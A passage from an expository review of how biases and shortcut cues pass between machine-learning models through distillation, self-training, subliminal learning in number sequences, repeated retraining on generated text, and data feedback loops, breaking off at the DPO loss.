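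Most students were smaller than their teachers, though, and a small network may be more biased even without distillation. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared each student with a network of the same size trained the same way without a teacher. On text, distillation changed accuracy on the correlation-breaking tests by at most about one point in either direction, so it didn't pass on the larger model's advantage on these difficult cases. On images, it usually lowered worst-group accuracy, by as much as 7.5 points for one combination of sizes. The distilled students did slightly better on ordinary test data.

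A larger teacher didn't reliably help. When the smallest students learned from a teacher one size above medium instead of a medium one, their measured reliance on the cue rose from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Debiasing transferred best between networks of similar size.

Cheng and colleagues tried three remedies for the 7.3-point loss. Starting the student from some of the teacher's weights reduced it to 6.5 points, and distilling through a series of intermediate-sized models reduced it to 5.9. Training both teacher and student on balanced or filtered data worked best, reducing the loss to 5.4 points.

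### A teacher that never learned the cue

A debiased teacher may still have some of its original bias. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (Chormai, Müller and Montavon, 2026) avoided this problem by planting a cue that the teacher had never trained on. *Subtask distillation* turns a large general model into a small one for a narrower task. The teachers could recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the students had to tell apart five kinds of wading bird, including flamingos and cranes.

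Chormai's team pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of the transfer images, with a different digit for each species. The digits in the test images were random. The teachers did not use the digits and classified at least 97% of the test images correctly, so any reliance on the digits must have come from the transfer data.

The table gives students' test accuracy in percent when none, half or all of the images had a digit. A student that used only the digit would score 20% in the last column.

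| Teacher and student | Method | None | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 to a smaller ResNet18 | Outputs only | 90.8 | 83.9 | 45.6 |
| | SubDistill | 93.6 | 91.7 | 86.4 |
| WideResNet101 to MobileNetV4 | Outputs only | 90.0 | 62.7 | 32.0 |
| | SubDistill | 96.8 | 92.7 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16 to EfficientFormerV2 | Outputs only | 91.9 | 72.7 | 24.0 |
| | SubDistill | 96.4 | 92.1 | 58.3 |

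Students that learned only from the teacher's outputs relied heavily on the digits, even though the teacher didn't. The middle column understates this, because half of its test images had no digit to mislead the student.

SubDistill, a method that Chormai and colleagues had developed earlier, also makes the student reproduce the parts of the teacher's internal activity that matter most for the five species, which are specific directions at four layers. Two images of flamingos with the same digit can differ in these directions, so a student can't match the teacher's activity from the digit alone. Matching internal activity isn't always enough, though, as three other methods that do so scored between 24% and 31% on the last two pairs when every image had a digit.

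Chormai and colleagues used images with random digits to choose each method's settings, which benefited all five methods. A developer who didn't know about the cue wouldn't have had such images.

*Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (2026) presents a method that is meant to work without knowledge of the cue. It saves a copy of the teacher from early in training, when in theory the teacher depends most on easy features, and trains the student to be less like that copy and more like the finished teacher. This improved accuracy on clean test data over ordinary distillation for 12 of 13 teacher–student pairs, but accuracy on clean data doesn't directly measure reliance on a shortcut.

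When the teacher itself relies on a shortcut, its training data need correcting too. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that the most easily identified cues in those data harmed teachers most, and recommends removing them first. A student may also exaggerate its teacher's errors. Lee and Lee describe earlier work on datasets with rare classes that found students became more accurate where the teacher was right and less accurate where it was wrong.

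### How a model can unlearn a shortcut from its own labels

In *self-training*, a model labels new data and then trains on those labels. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) proved in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* that this can remove a shortcut, even though the model's mistakes become training labels.

Their main theorem covers linear models and makes three assumptions:

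- The spurious feature has no correlation with the label in the new data.
- The core feature separates the classes well, and its values form smooth clusters without sharp gaps.
- The first model is already fairly accurate on the new data and doesn't rely too much on the spurious feature.

In their version, the model relabels the new data after every training step. This is equivalent to minimising the average of $e^{-|t|}$, where $t$ is the model's score for an example and its sign gives the predicted label. The true label doesn't appear in this loss, so a more confident prediction lowers it whether or not the prediction is correct.

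Suppose the core feature contributes 3 to an example's score. Without the cue, the loss is $e^{-3}$, or 0.050. If the model also uses the cue, which in the new data is equally likely to add or subtract 1, the average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{-4} + e^{-2}\right) \approx 0.077$$

The cue now acts as noise. The loss rises more when the cue lowers the score than it falls when the cue raises it, so training reduces the weight on the cue. Under the three assumptions, this weight shrinks exponentially towards zero.

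The effect reverses for an example on which the core feature contributes nothing. The loss is 1 without the cue, but with it the score is always 1 or −1 and the loss falls to 0.37. Using the irrelevant feature makes the model more confident, so the weight on the cue grows. In this illustration, one such example outweighs 23 of the confident ones. Examples on which the model is extremely confident have almost no loss left to reduce, so they do little to keep the weight down. Self-training can therefore strengthen a shortcut even when the model classifies most of the new data correctly and confidently, if a small group of examples has scores near zero. The assumption about smooth clusters rules this case out.

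Chen and colleagues also tested neural networks. In one experiment, hair colour matched gender perfectly in the labelled photographs but not in the new ones. Self-training raised the accuracy of predicting gender in the new photographs from 81% to 88%. Another experiment used ten classes of coloured digits, with a colour that matched the label 95% of the time. Self-training raised accuracy on new digits from 82% to 91%.

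A closer analysis of a two-class version moderately supports the mechanism. Self-training corrected 349 of 10,000 test predictions and made 86 correct ones wrong. Of the corrections, 271 followed the predicted pattern, in which colour had less influence after self-training and the digit's shape produced a more confident prediction.

As in Perfors and Navarro's model of Bayesian learners, this correction depends on inputs from outside the chain. If the new photographs have the same correlation as the old ones, the cue still predicts the label, and there is no reason to expect self-training to remove it.

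### Wrong labels that reinforce themselves

When Chen and colleagues made colour match the label in 97% of the labelled digits instead of 95%, the first model was only 72% accurate on the new data. Self-training then lowered its accuracy to 67%. A model that relies mostly on colour assigns labels that agree with colour, and training on those labels makes it rely on colour even more. Researchers call this *confirmation bias*, because the model trains on its own wrong labels as if they were correct.

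Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, describe the same problem in *object detection*, where a model must locate the objects in an image as well as name them. A detector trained in clear weather might learn from its own labels for foggy images. Wrong labels distort its features, and the distorted features lead to more wrong labels in the next round. Errors or gaps in the original annotations can also carry over and grow. Many detectors first propose regions of the image and then classify them, so if a detector never proposes the region around a pedestrian in fog, a better classifier can't recover the pedestrian.

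Whether self-training helps thus depends heavily on the first model's accuracy. Chen's theory shows that a threshold can exist, but the digit experiments suggest it is hard to locate in advance, since a two-point change in the correlation reversed the result. A developer could use a small labelled sample of the new data to check whether self-training helps.

### Preferences hidden in number sequences

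A student can also acquire a bias from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A prompt instructs the teacher to love cats, for example, and the teacher then continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
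2. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. A student that starts from the same base model trains on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

Students trained this way often answer "cat" more frequently than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect consistently in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but less consistently in open models such as Qwen2.5-7B.

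Transfer through number sequences differs from learning to recognise waterbirds by the water. In Waterbirds, the background and the label appear together in the data, so a person can name the cue, count how often it is right and add examples that break the pattern. In the number sequences, the information lies in small differences between the numbers the teacher writes with the instruction and those it would write without it. No number is a sign of a cat in any ordinary sense, so a filter that looks for a visible cue has nothing to remove, and developers would have to test the student itself. The student's starting weights also matter much more. Many kinds of network can learn that water goes with waterbirds, but transfer through numbers is strongest when teacher and student begin with the same weights.

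### The role of a shared starting model

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by this shared start, and a simplified version of their argument is short. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount $\Delta$. On the training inputs, their outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this change and the direction of the teacher is

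$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J\,\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about, and learning to imitate numbers can change its answers about animals. The argument requires the same $J$ for both models, so they must start alike. It applies directly only to teachers that acquired their preference through training, which excludes the cat experiment, where the teacher and student start with identical weights and only the prompt differs.

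Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, likewise argue that the student and teacher must share a starting point. In their view, the link between a preference and a change in the numbers is essentially random, so a student can pick up the preference from the numbers only if its network has the same random links. They allow that a shared starting point may be unnecessary if training on similar data produces the same links in different networks.

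*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) provides some support for that exception. The experiments used versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model, that differed in starting weights, pretraining data order, or both. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median increase among those students.

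| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared start is therefore not necessary, but the effect is far weaker without it. In OLMo, a second family of models, sharing the pretraining text mattered at least as much as sharing the starting weights, with median increases of 3.4 points for shared text and 2.1 for shared weights. Transfer even occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures.

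Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal can lie simply in how often each number appears. When they replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same overall frequencies, these produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Someone could therefore detect something unusual by comparing the frequencies with those of an unbiased model, but probably couldn't tell that it concerned an animal.

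### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning depends on the fine-tuning method. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) keeps a model's original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$, to it. The *rank* is the number of columns in $B$. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, LoRA with rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

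In these experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It disappeared when all the weights were trained.

The effect also depended on the prompt. One student learned from a teacher biased towards wolves, with Qwen's default introduction ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud...") in the student's prompt. After training, the student answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time when given the same introduction. Without it, the student did so 12.9% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training. Applying the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" reproduced most of the effect for cats and eagles. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably.

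Several later results contradict the claim about LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that lower ranks need larger learning rates. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak disappeared and transfer weakened as the rank increased. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

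According to Feng and colleagues, other ways of restricting the student have the same effect as LoRA, so LoRA isn't essential. Rank-256 students trained on 10,000 sequences barely acquired the preference, but adding a penalty on large weights made them acquire it about as strongly as rank-8 students. Training on more distinct sequences also strengthened the transfer, but repeating the same ones didn't. Full fine-tuning transferred the preference too, but it needed orders of magnitude more data than rank-2 LoRA.

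The proposed explanation is that a restricted student has to find a simple change that accounts for all the sequences, and adopting the teacher's preference is one such change. An unrestricted student can fit the sequences in other ways. Similarly, on Waterbirds, a strong weight penalty made models trained in the ordinary way rely more on the background.

Feng and colleagues report each result at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures show how large the effect can be and may exceed what a typical developer would see. But other groups have also found transfer outside low-rank LoRA. Tang and colleagues observed it in Pythia with full fine-tuning. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), models trained on numbers produced more images related to the teacher's preference. This held for 9 of 12 students at rank 64 and 10 of 12 at rank 256. Fully fine-tuned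 students of a teacher that preferred cats also generated more cats than the original model. Separately, the sensitivity to prompts means that a test with the wrong prompt could miss a preference the student has acquired.

### A teacher that loves vermilion and a student that prefers red

Most experiments check only whether the student acquires the teacher's own preference. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, checked related ones too. They gave teachers one of 30 preferences from a category such as colours, animals or cities, trained a student on each teacher's outputs, and measured how much the probability of all 30 answers changed. For a teacher's preference $z$ and a possible answer $z'$, the measure is

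$$SL(z, z') = \text{average over questions of } \log\frac{P_{\text{after}}(z')}{P_{\text{before}}(z')}$$

The teacher's own preference gained the most in about 25% of the 900 cases, compared with the 3% expected by chance. Another answer gained more in the other 678 cases (75.3%), including 508 in which an answer from the same group, such as another shade of the same colour, did so. Preferences spread more strongly within groups than between them in all 30 conditions, which covered five models and several kinds of data, including Python code and solutions to maths problems.

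In one case, the teacher preferred vermilion. Early in training, the student's probabilities for red, scarlet, crimson and vermilion all rose by similar amounts. By the end, the log probability had risen by 10.89 for "red" and 6.21 for "scarlet" relative to a control student, but by only 0.16 for "vermilion". The original model nearly always answered "blue", and log probabilities can make changes to very unlikely answers look large. But Zhao and Zhong found the same general pattern when they ranked answers by their final probabilities.

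Every student in their experiments started from the same model as its teacher, so it's unclear whether groups of preferences also pass between different models. When the starting model is shared, checking only for the teacher's own preference can be misleading. A developer who asked only about vermilion would have found that its probability rose by about 17%, and missed that the probability of red rose more than 50,000-fold.

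## Experiments that retrain models on their own text

Most of the distillation and self-training experiments stopped after one model had learned from another. If developers train each new model on the previous model's output, a bias has more chances to grow, though it may also level off or fade. Researchers have run such chains for four to 90 rounds with language models, image classifiers and image generators. Their results are hard to compare because the setups differ.

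### Choices that shape the result

A developer can start every round from the same base model or continue from the last round's model. If every round starts from the base model, each model receives the same amount of training, so a steady trend over the rounds comes from the data. If training continues from round to round, the fifth model has trained five times as long as the first, and some of the changes in its weights would have happened whatever text it was trained on.

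Researchers also have to decide whether each round's text replaces the old data or is added to it. If it replaces the old data, a kind of example that drops out may be lost for good. When the text accumulates, the early examples stay in the training set but make up a shrinking share of it. In *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches for their image classifiers, keeping all the original images but dropping the oldest generated ones as new ones arrived.

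Real data can enter the training set in every round, sometimes without anyone describing the set as a mixture of real and generated text. For example, if a model generates text by continuing the openings of human-written texts, those openings may end up in the next training set.

Finally, a study needs a control chain that trains for equally long on real data, because extra training alone can change a model.

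### Generated text or just more training?

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) includes such a control for two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In the self-training chain, each model continued training only on text from the previous round's model. In the control chain, the model continued training on a new portion of real text each round, with the same number of training steps and tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers measured *perplexity* on unseen real text. A perplexity of 30 means that a model's predictions of the next token are as uncertain as a choice among 30 equally likely tokens.

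Pythia started with a perplexity of 23.2. The control, trained on real text, rose to about 30 and stayed there, while the self-trained model reached roughly 64 after five rounds, 2.13 times the control's level. On a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of the self-trained model's rise would have happened with real text too. Gemma's control improved with further training, and its self-trained model ended at 1.46 times the control's perplexity. Comparing the final self-trained models with their starting points would therefore have overstated the harm from generated text for Pythia and understated it for Gemma.

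Gupte and colleagues tested whether self-training makes a model harder to inspect, though they didn't track a social bias or a planted cue. They used *sparse autoencoders*, tools that split a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Pythia, information that had been concentrated in a few features spread over more of them, even after the researchers adapted the autoencoder to the new model. Switching off selected features to remove a spurious correlation also worked less well. In Gemma, adapting the autoencoder largely reversed the spreading but only partly restored the ability to remove the correlation. An inherited shortcut might therefore be harder to repair after several rounds, but the evidence is weak because the researchers ran each chain only once.

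### Fairness collapse

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, published in August 2026, is the most direct test of whether self-training strengthens a social bias. The researchers use "fairness collapse" to mean a bias that grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. Men and women were still unevenly spread across the professions, so gender remained a usable cue. For example, about nine in ten nurses in the test data are women.

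In the test, the model reads a biography and chooses between the person's real profession and a similar one, for example between nurse and physician. For each profession, the researchers subtracted the accuracy on women's biographies from the accuracy on men's. They squared the 28 differences, averaged them and took the square root. The result, called the *gender gap*, was 10.3 percentage points in the original model and 13.2 after training on the human biographies.

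Five rounds of training on generated biographies followed. In *seeded* generation, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so nearly half of the resulting text was still human-written. In *few-shot* generation, it saw three human biographies from a profession and wrote a new one. The researchers ran both methods with continued training and with restarts. (The paper describes the starting point for the restarts both as the base model and as the model trained on human biographies.)

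The table gives the gender gap in points, followed by the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last row shows a control model that kept training on the same human biographies.

| Chain | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded, continued | 13.2 / 42.1 | 15.8 / 42.0 | 15.4 / 39.5 | 15.9 / 35.5 | 20.4 / 33.8 | 19.4 / 32.1 |
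| Few-shot, continued | 13.2 / 42.1 | 16.4 / 40.6 | 18.8 / 38.8 | 15.6 / 29.2 | 13.9 / 26.9 | 13.5 / 24.6 |
| Seeded, restarted | 13.2 / 42.1 | 17.5 / 42.2 | 17.4 / 40.3 | 14.2 / 39.9 | 18.3 / 39.3 | 17.9 / 39.1 |
| Few-shot, restarted | 13.2 / 42.1 | 16.4 / 41.5 | 16.4 / 40.7 | 18.2 / 39.8 | 19.7 / 39.4 | 18.9 / 37.3 |
| Human text, continued | 13.2 / 42.1 | 12.6 / 40.3 | 11.3 / 38.2 | 12.4 / 36.3 | 12.6 / 34.6 | – |

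The researchers conclude that bias grows before ability declines. The first round supports this, since the gap widened by 2.7 to 4.3 points in all four chains while MMLU scores fell by at most 1.6 points. The restarted few-shot chain fits this conclusion best. By round four, its gap had grown by half, its MMLU score had fallen by less than three points, and its accuracy at recognising professions had risen from 80% to 83%.

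The continued chains fit less well. With seeded generation, the gap barely moved between rounds one and three, while the MMLU score fell by more than six points. The gap jumped to 20.4 only after that. With few-shot generation, the gap peaked at 18.8, then shrank as the MMLU score dropped to 24.6%, about chance level for four options. The gap probably shrank because the model was losing ability rather than becoming less biased. A model that gives everyone the same answer has no gender gap, and this one's accuracy at recognising professions had fallen to 72%.

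After the same amount of training, the seeded chain scored 33.8% on MMLU and the control scored 34.6%, so nearly all of the seeded chain's decline came from repeated training on biographies. The control's gender gap stayed between 11.3 and 12.6 points. In this chain, the generated text therefore seems to have increased the bias while doing almost no extra damage to general knowledge. This strengthens the result about bias, but the order in which bias and MMLU changed provides little evidence about model collapse. In the few-shot chain, about half of the decline in MMLU by round four came from the generated text.

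The exact size of the increase is uncertain, because the researchers report no repeated runs or margins of error, and four of the 28 professions (interior designers, attorneys, physicians and pastors) account for about two thirds of the squared differences at the peak of 20.4. For physicians, the difference went from 5 points to 44 and then to 12 in three successive rounds, so part of the peak may be noise.

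The result for attorneys is more consistent and looks like a shortcut based on gender. The alternative answer is "paralegal", and most paralegal biographies are of women. Before any training on biographies, the model was equally accurate on male and female attorneys. After training on human biographies, it mistook female attorneys for paralegals 20.5 points more often than male attorneys. The difference rose to 49.0 points over five rounds of continued training with seeded generation.

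Other measures of bias gave mixed results. One score, which measures how much the model's probabilities vary between gendered versions of a sentence, doubled in the same chain. But on a test that pairs stereotypical sentences with less stereotypical ones, the model preferred the stereotype in 57.8% of cases at the start and 55.6% at the end. The researchers also point out that perplexity improved as the bias grew. This is not good evidence that the models were getting better at predicting language, because the researchers measured perplexity on the text the model had just trained on, and it improved in the control as well.

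### Structure that rises and then falls

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, from May 2026, uses longer chains and larger models. The researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two open models from 2023, for ten rounds, starting each round from the base model. In every round, the latest model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and these continuations replaced the earlier training data. The researchers ran each version of the experiment five times.

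The main measure was *systematicity*, the correlation between how much sentences differ in meaning and how much they differ in grammatical form. It is high if sentences about one person giving something to another all use the same construction. In LLaMA-2, systematicity rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by round three, then fell to 0.31 by round ten. Accuracy on a separate test of handling new combinations of familiar words followed the same pattern, rising from 34% to 39% and then falling to 21%.

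The researchers explain this with the trade-off between learning and communication that Kirby and colleagues proposed for human languages. Simplification at first makes the text more regular, but without pressure to communicate, it eventually removes useful distinctions too.

To test this, they compared three ways of choosing each round's training text:

- With no filter, systematicity ended at 0.31.
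- When they kept a random 70% of the passages, it ended at 0.33, which was not a significant difference.
- When they kept the best 70%, it ended at 0.48.

The quality filter used a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, to score each passage on whether it contained enough information to answer questions about it, whether its statements were consistent with each other, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. The random filter removed just as much text, so the benefit must have come from which passages the quality filter kept.

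The evidence that learning itself creates the early rise is weaker. To rule out that the first rounds had merely cleaned up messy human text, the researchers also started chains from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. Systematicity still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33.

Rare forms disappeared fastest. The researchers sorted 50 grammatical constructions by frequency and measured the diversity within each quarter of the list. After ten rounds, the rarest quarter had kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter had kept 88%. Rhetorical questions and other constructions that depend on context disappeared earlier than plain statements. Irregular verbs declined by 43% without the quality filter and by 15% with it. By round three, the models were writing "wringed" instead of "wrung", though they mostly kept using the far more common "went"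 to the end.

These findings concern linguistic structure. The researchers didn't plant a cue or measure whether a model relied on one. If texts that contradict a spurious correlation are also rare, they might be among the first to disappear, but rare combinations such as "male nurse" may not behave like rare wording. A quality filter that preserves grammar won't necessarily preserve such combinations.

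### When feedback amplifies a dataset's bias

In earlier work, *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) studied which models amplify a bias when their outputs are added to the training data. They give the example of photographs of female healthcare workers that don't show whether the person is a doctor or a nurse. Two thirds are labeled "nurse". A classifier that always gives the most probable answer labels every new photograph "nurse", so adding as many new photographs as old ones raises the share of "nurse" labels from 67% to 83%. A classifier that answers "nurse" two thirds of the time leaves the share unchanged, but it is right about only 56% of the photographs, compared with 67% for the first classifier.

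Taori and Hashimoto call a training method *faithful* if the bias in a model's outputs stays close to the bias in its training data. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the two. Between rounds, people add $m$ labelled examples and the current model adds $k$. In the long run, the model contributes a share $q = k/(m+k)$ of the data. If $E$ is the model's bias beyond that of human labels, the training data have an excess bias of $qE$, to which the next model adds at most $\delta$. Once the loop has settled,

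$$E \leq qE + \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad E \leq \frac{\delta}{1-q} = \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If half of the new labels are human, the loop can at most double the amplification of a single round. If one in five is human, the limit is five times the amplification of a single round. Without any human labels, this formula sets no limit.

Griffiths and Kalish's samplers pick a whole rule at random and gradually lose the information in the original data. Here, a faithful model instead reproduces the frequencies in its data, and $\delta$ includes any shift caused by its prior.

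Taori and Hashimoto tested their bound in three settings, always keeping the old data. In a set of small images, half of them of dogs, $\delta$ was small. After 90 rounds, the share of "dog" predictions had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 when it supplied half. Accuracy improved because the dataset had grown tenfold.

Another experiment in the same study used the photographs from *Men Also Like Shopping*, restricted to activities in which women were over-represented. Women made up 70% of the people in the data, but the first model predicted women 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of new labels and 95% when it supplied half. Even when it supplied half, about 69% of all the labels in the final training set still came from humans. Most of the amplification happened in the first round, before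 any feedback. For activities that mostly involved men, predictions shifted further toward men.

In the third setting, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completed sentences and supplied 80% of the new data. The researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. The human data averaged 0.1 quotation marks per completion. With *nucleus sampling*, which draws each word at random from the most likely options, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With *beam search*, which looks for the most probable continuation, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the bound allowed. The bound doesn't strictly apply to beam search, because its outputs aren't guaranteed to be faithful.

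Amplification can make the text less toxic. About 23% of the human completions were toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first models' completions. With beam search, the rate fell to 11.5%, so the feedback widened the models' existing difference from the human data.

Training GPT-2 for five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its data, made beam search much more stable, and the final count of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. Puli and colleagues showed that memorising the exceptions can help a shortcut survive in a single round of training. Over repeated rounds, however, a model that memorises can reproduce exceptions about as often as they occur in its data, which stops the majority pattern from taking over. The longer training also made the text less coherent and raised the share copied from the training data from 11% to 25%.

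### Fairness feedback loops

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied the effects on groups of people, or on coloured digits standing in for them. In one set-up, a fixed generator supplied the images and each classifier learned from its predecessor's labels. Over 40 rounds, accuracy fell by 10% to 15% on two kinds of coloured digits. On the harder kind, photographs of house numbers, the gap between how often the two colour groups received the favourable label grew by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

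The damage was greater when each image generator also trained on the previous generator's images. Wyllie and colleagues judged that the images were no longer useful by round 15 for handwritten digits and by round 5 for house numbers and faces. The smaller gender group eventually disappeared from the generated celebrity portraits.

Which group or label becomes dominant can be an accident. The handwritten digits merged into something resembling an 8, a digit the experimenters had put in the favoured class, so that class took over. The balance between the colours hardly changed. With celebrity portraits, the majority gender took over, but the favoured label declined. A developer therefore can't predict the result of repeated retraining just from which group was larger at the start.

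Wyllie and colleagues compared each classifier with the labels from its predecessor and found accuracy close to 100% and almost no difference in error rates between groups. A developer who takes test labels from the same chain of models would therefore measure nearly perfect results in every round, even as accuracy on the original data declines.

### Adding fresh real data

Real data limit amplification in Taori and Hashimoto's bound, much as they lowered the spurious rule's share in the two-hypothesis example. Wyllie and colleagues also found that the decline was considerably slower when half the training data were real. But to imitate users who leave a service that works badly for them, they drew the real examples in proportions that matched the previous classifier's predictions, so even the real half could become less diverse.

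How much real data a developer needs depends on how strongly one round amplifies the bias. One human label in five was ample for the dog pictures, but half was not enough for the activity photographs. In the biographies, the gender gap grew even though humans wrote nearly half of each seeded biography. Human openings don't correct the generated endings, which may contain much of the information about a person's work.

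Fresh data can only pull a bias towards the level they contain. If 95% of new bird photographs show the expected background, adding the photographs brings back the 5% of exceptions that a chain of models may have lost, but the correlation stays at 95%. To weaken the original shortcut, a developer has to collect more of the exceptions.

When several developers train on each other's text, one company's share of real data isn't the only thing that matters. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analysed networks in which each model trains on its own real data plus a weighted mixture of text or images from the others. Suppose two models train on each other's output. Let $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ measure how much each model magnifies a small change in the generated data it receives. These numbers grow with the weight that a developer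 gives to generated data. A small disturbance dies out if

$$\sqrt{\beta_1 \beta_2} < 1$$

One model with $\beta = 1.5$ and another with $\beta = 0.5$ give 0.87, so the pair is stable even though one model magnifies disturbances. A cautious developer's model can also become part of an unstable loop because its partner's $\beta$ is high. The theorem covers only networks already close to a resting point, and it doesn't guarantee that the resting point is a good one. Models with different real data generally don't settle where each would have alone, and they tend to become more alike.

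### Keeping old data

Accumulating data across rounds, rather than replacing it, protects against losing rare cases by chance. Suppose each round produces 1,000 examples, a cue agrees with the label in 80% of the real ones, and each model reproduces the rate in its training data except for sampling error. If each batch replaces the last, the standard deviation of this rate across many chains of models is about 4 points after ten rounds and 32 after 1,000. If the batches accumulate, each new one is a smaller share of the total, and the standard deviation never exceeds about 1.6 points.

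Accumulation is less effective against a bias that pushes the same way in every round. Taori and Hashimoto's full bound, which accounts for the growing dataset, limits the excess bias to $3.0\,\delta$ after ten rounds and $5.2\,\delta$ after 100 if all new labels come from models and each batch is as large as the original dataset. If each batch replaces the last, the same reasoning gives limits of $11\,\delta$ and $101\,\delta$, capped at the maximum possible bias. Keeping old data therefore greatly slows this growth, but stopping it requires a steady share of new human data or a model that adds no bias of its own.

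This may be why results on accumulation look more reassuring in research on model collapse than in research on bias. Gupte and colleagues list accumulation among the proposed remedies for collapse, where the concern is lost diversity and growing error. Taori and Hashimoto never discarded any data, yet the activity photographs still became more skewed.

### Filtering and rebalancing

The quality filter in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* worked under favourable conditions. The judge was larger than the models that wrote the text, so it brought in knowledge from outside the chain. A judge from a different model family, Flan-T5-XL, gave a similar result. The filter's tests were also closely related to what the researchers wanted to preserve, because it is hard to answer questions about a passage without clear structure.

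A skewed correlation is harder to catch with a filter that scores one text at a time. Each biography of a female nurse can be accurate and well written, and the problem appears only in the proportions across the whole dataset. If a judge's preferences decide which texts remain, the judge's biases can also enter the dataset. Experiments with repeated preference training examine this effect.

Some filters could even favour the shortcut. One filter that Zhang and colleagues designed scores the generated images using the previous round's classifier and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then removes the images with the least certain scores. A classifier that relies on colour may be least certain about digits whose colour and shape conflict, so the filter could remove the examples that the next classifier would need to unlearn the cue.

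Wyllie and colleagues rebalanced the training data by drawing more examples than each batch needed, usually 25% more, and trying to fill equal quotas for every combination of label and group. On coloured digits, chains of classifiers with this step had higher accuracy than chains without it, and smaller differences in how often each group received the favourable label. The step helped less when half of the data were real, since there was less damage to prevent.

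The method requires a reliable group label for every example, and it can't select examples that the generator no longer produces. In an experiment with faces from seven racial groups, the first generator produced mostly white faces, and rebalancing the classifiers' batches didn't make the results fairer. Oversampling a small group also exposes its examples to more rounds of relabelling and copying. On the handwritten digits, the gap in error rates between the colour groups began to widen after about round 15, even as the favourable labels became more evenly distributed.

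## Experiments with repeated preference training

Most of the models in the retraining experiments learned to imitate text or labels from an earlier model. Chatbot developers also use *preference training*, in which a model learns from judgements about its answers. A round has three steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to each prompt.
2. A judge ranks them. The judge can be a person, another language model or a *reward model*, a network that has learned from human comparisons to give each answer a score.
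3. The developer trains the model to make the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

The updated model then writes the answers for the next round. If the judge tends to favour longer answers, the model is trained to write them, and the same judge rewards length again in every round.

### The DPO loss

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a developer trains a reward model on human comparisons, then trains the language model to get high scores without moving too far from a reference model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the reward model and learns directly from ranked pairs. Its loss is

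$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

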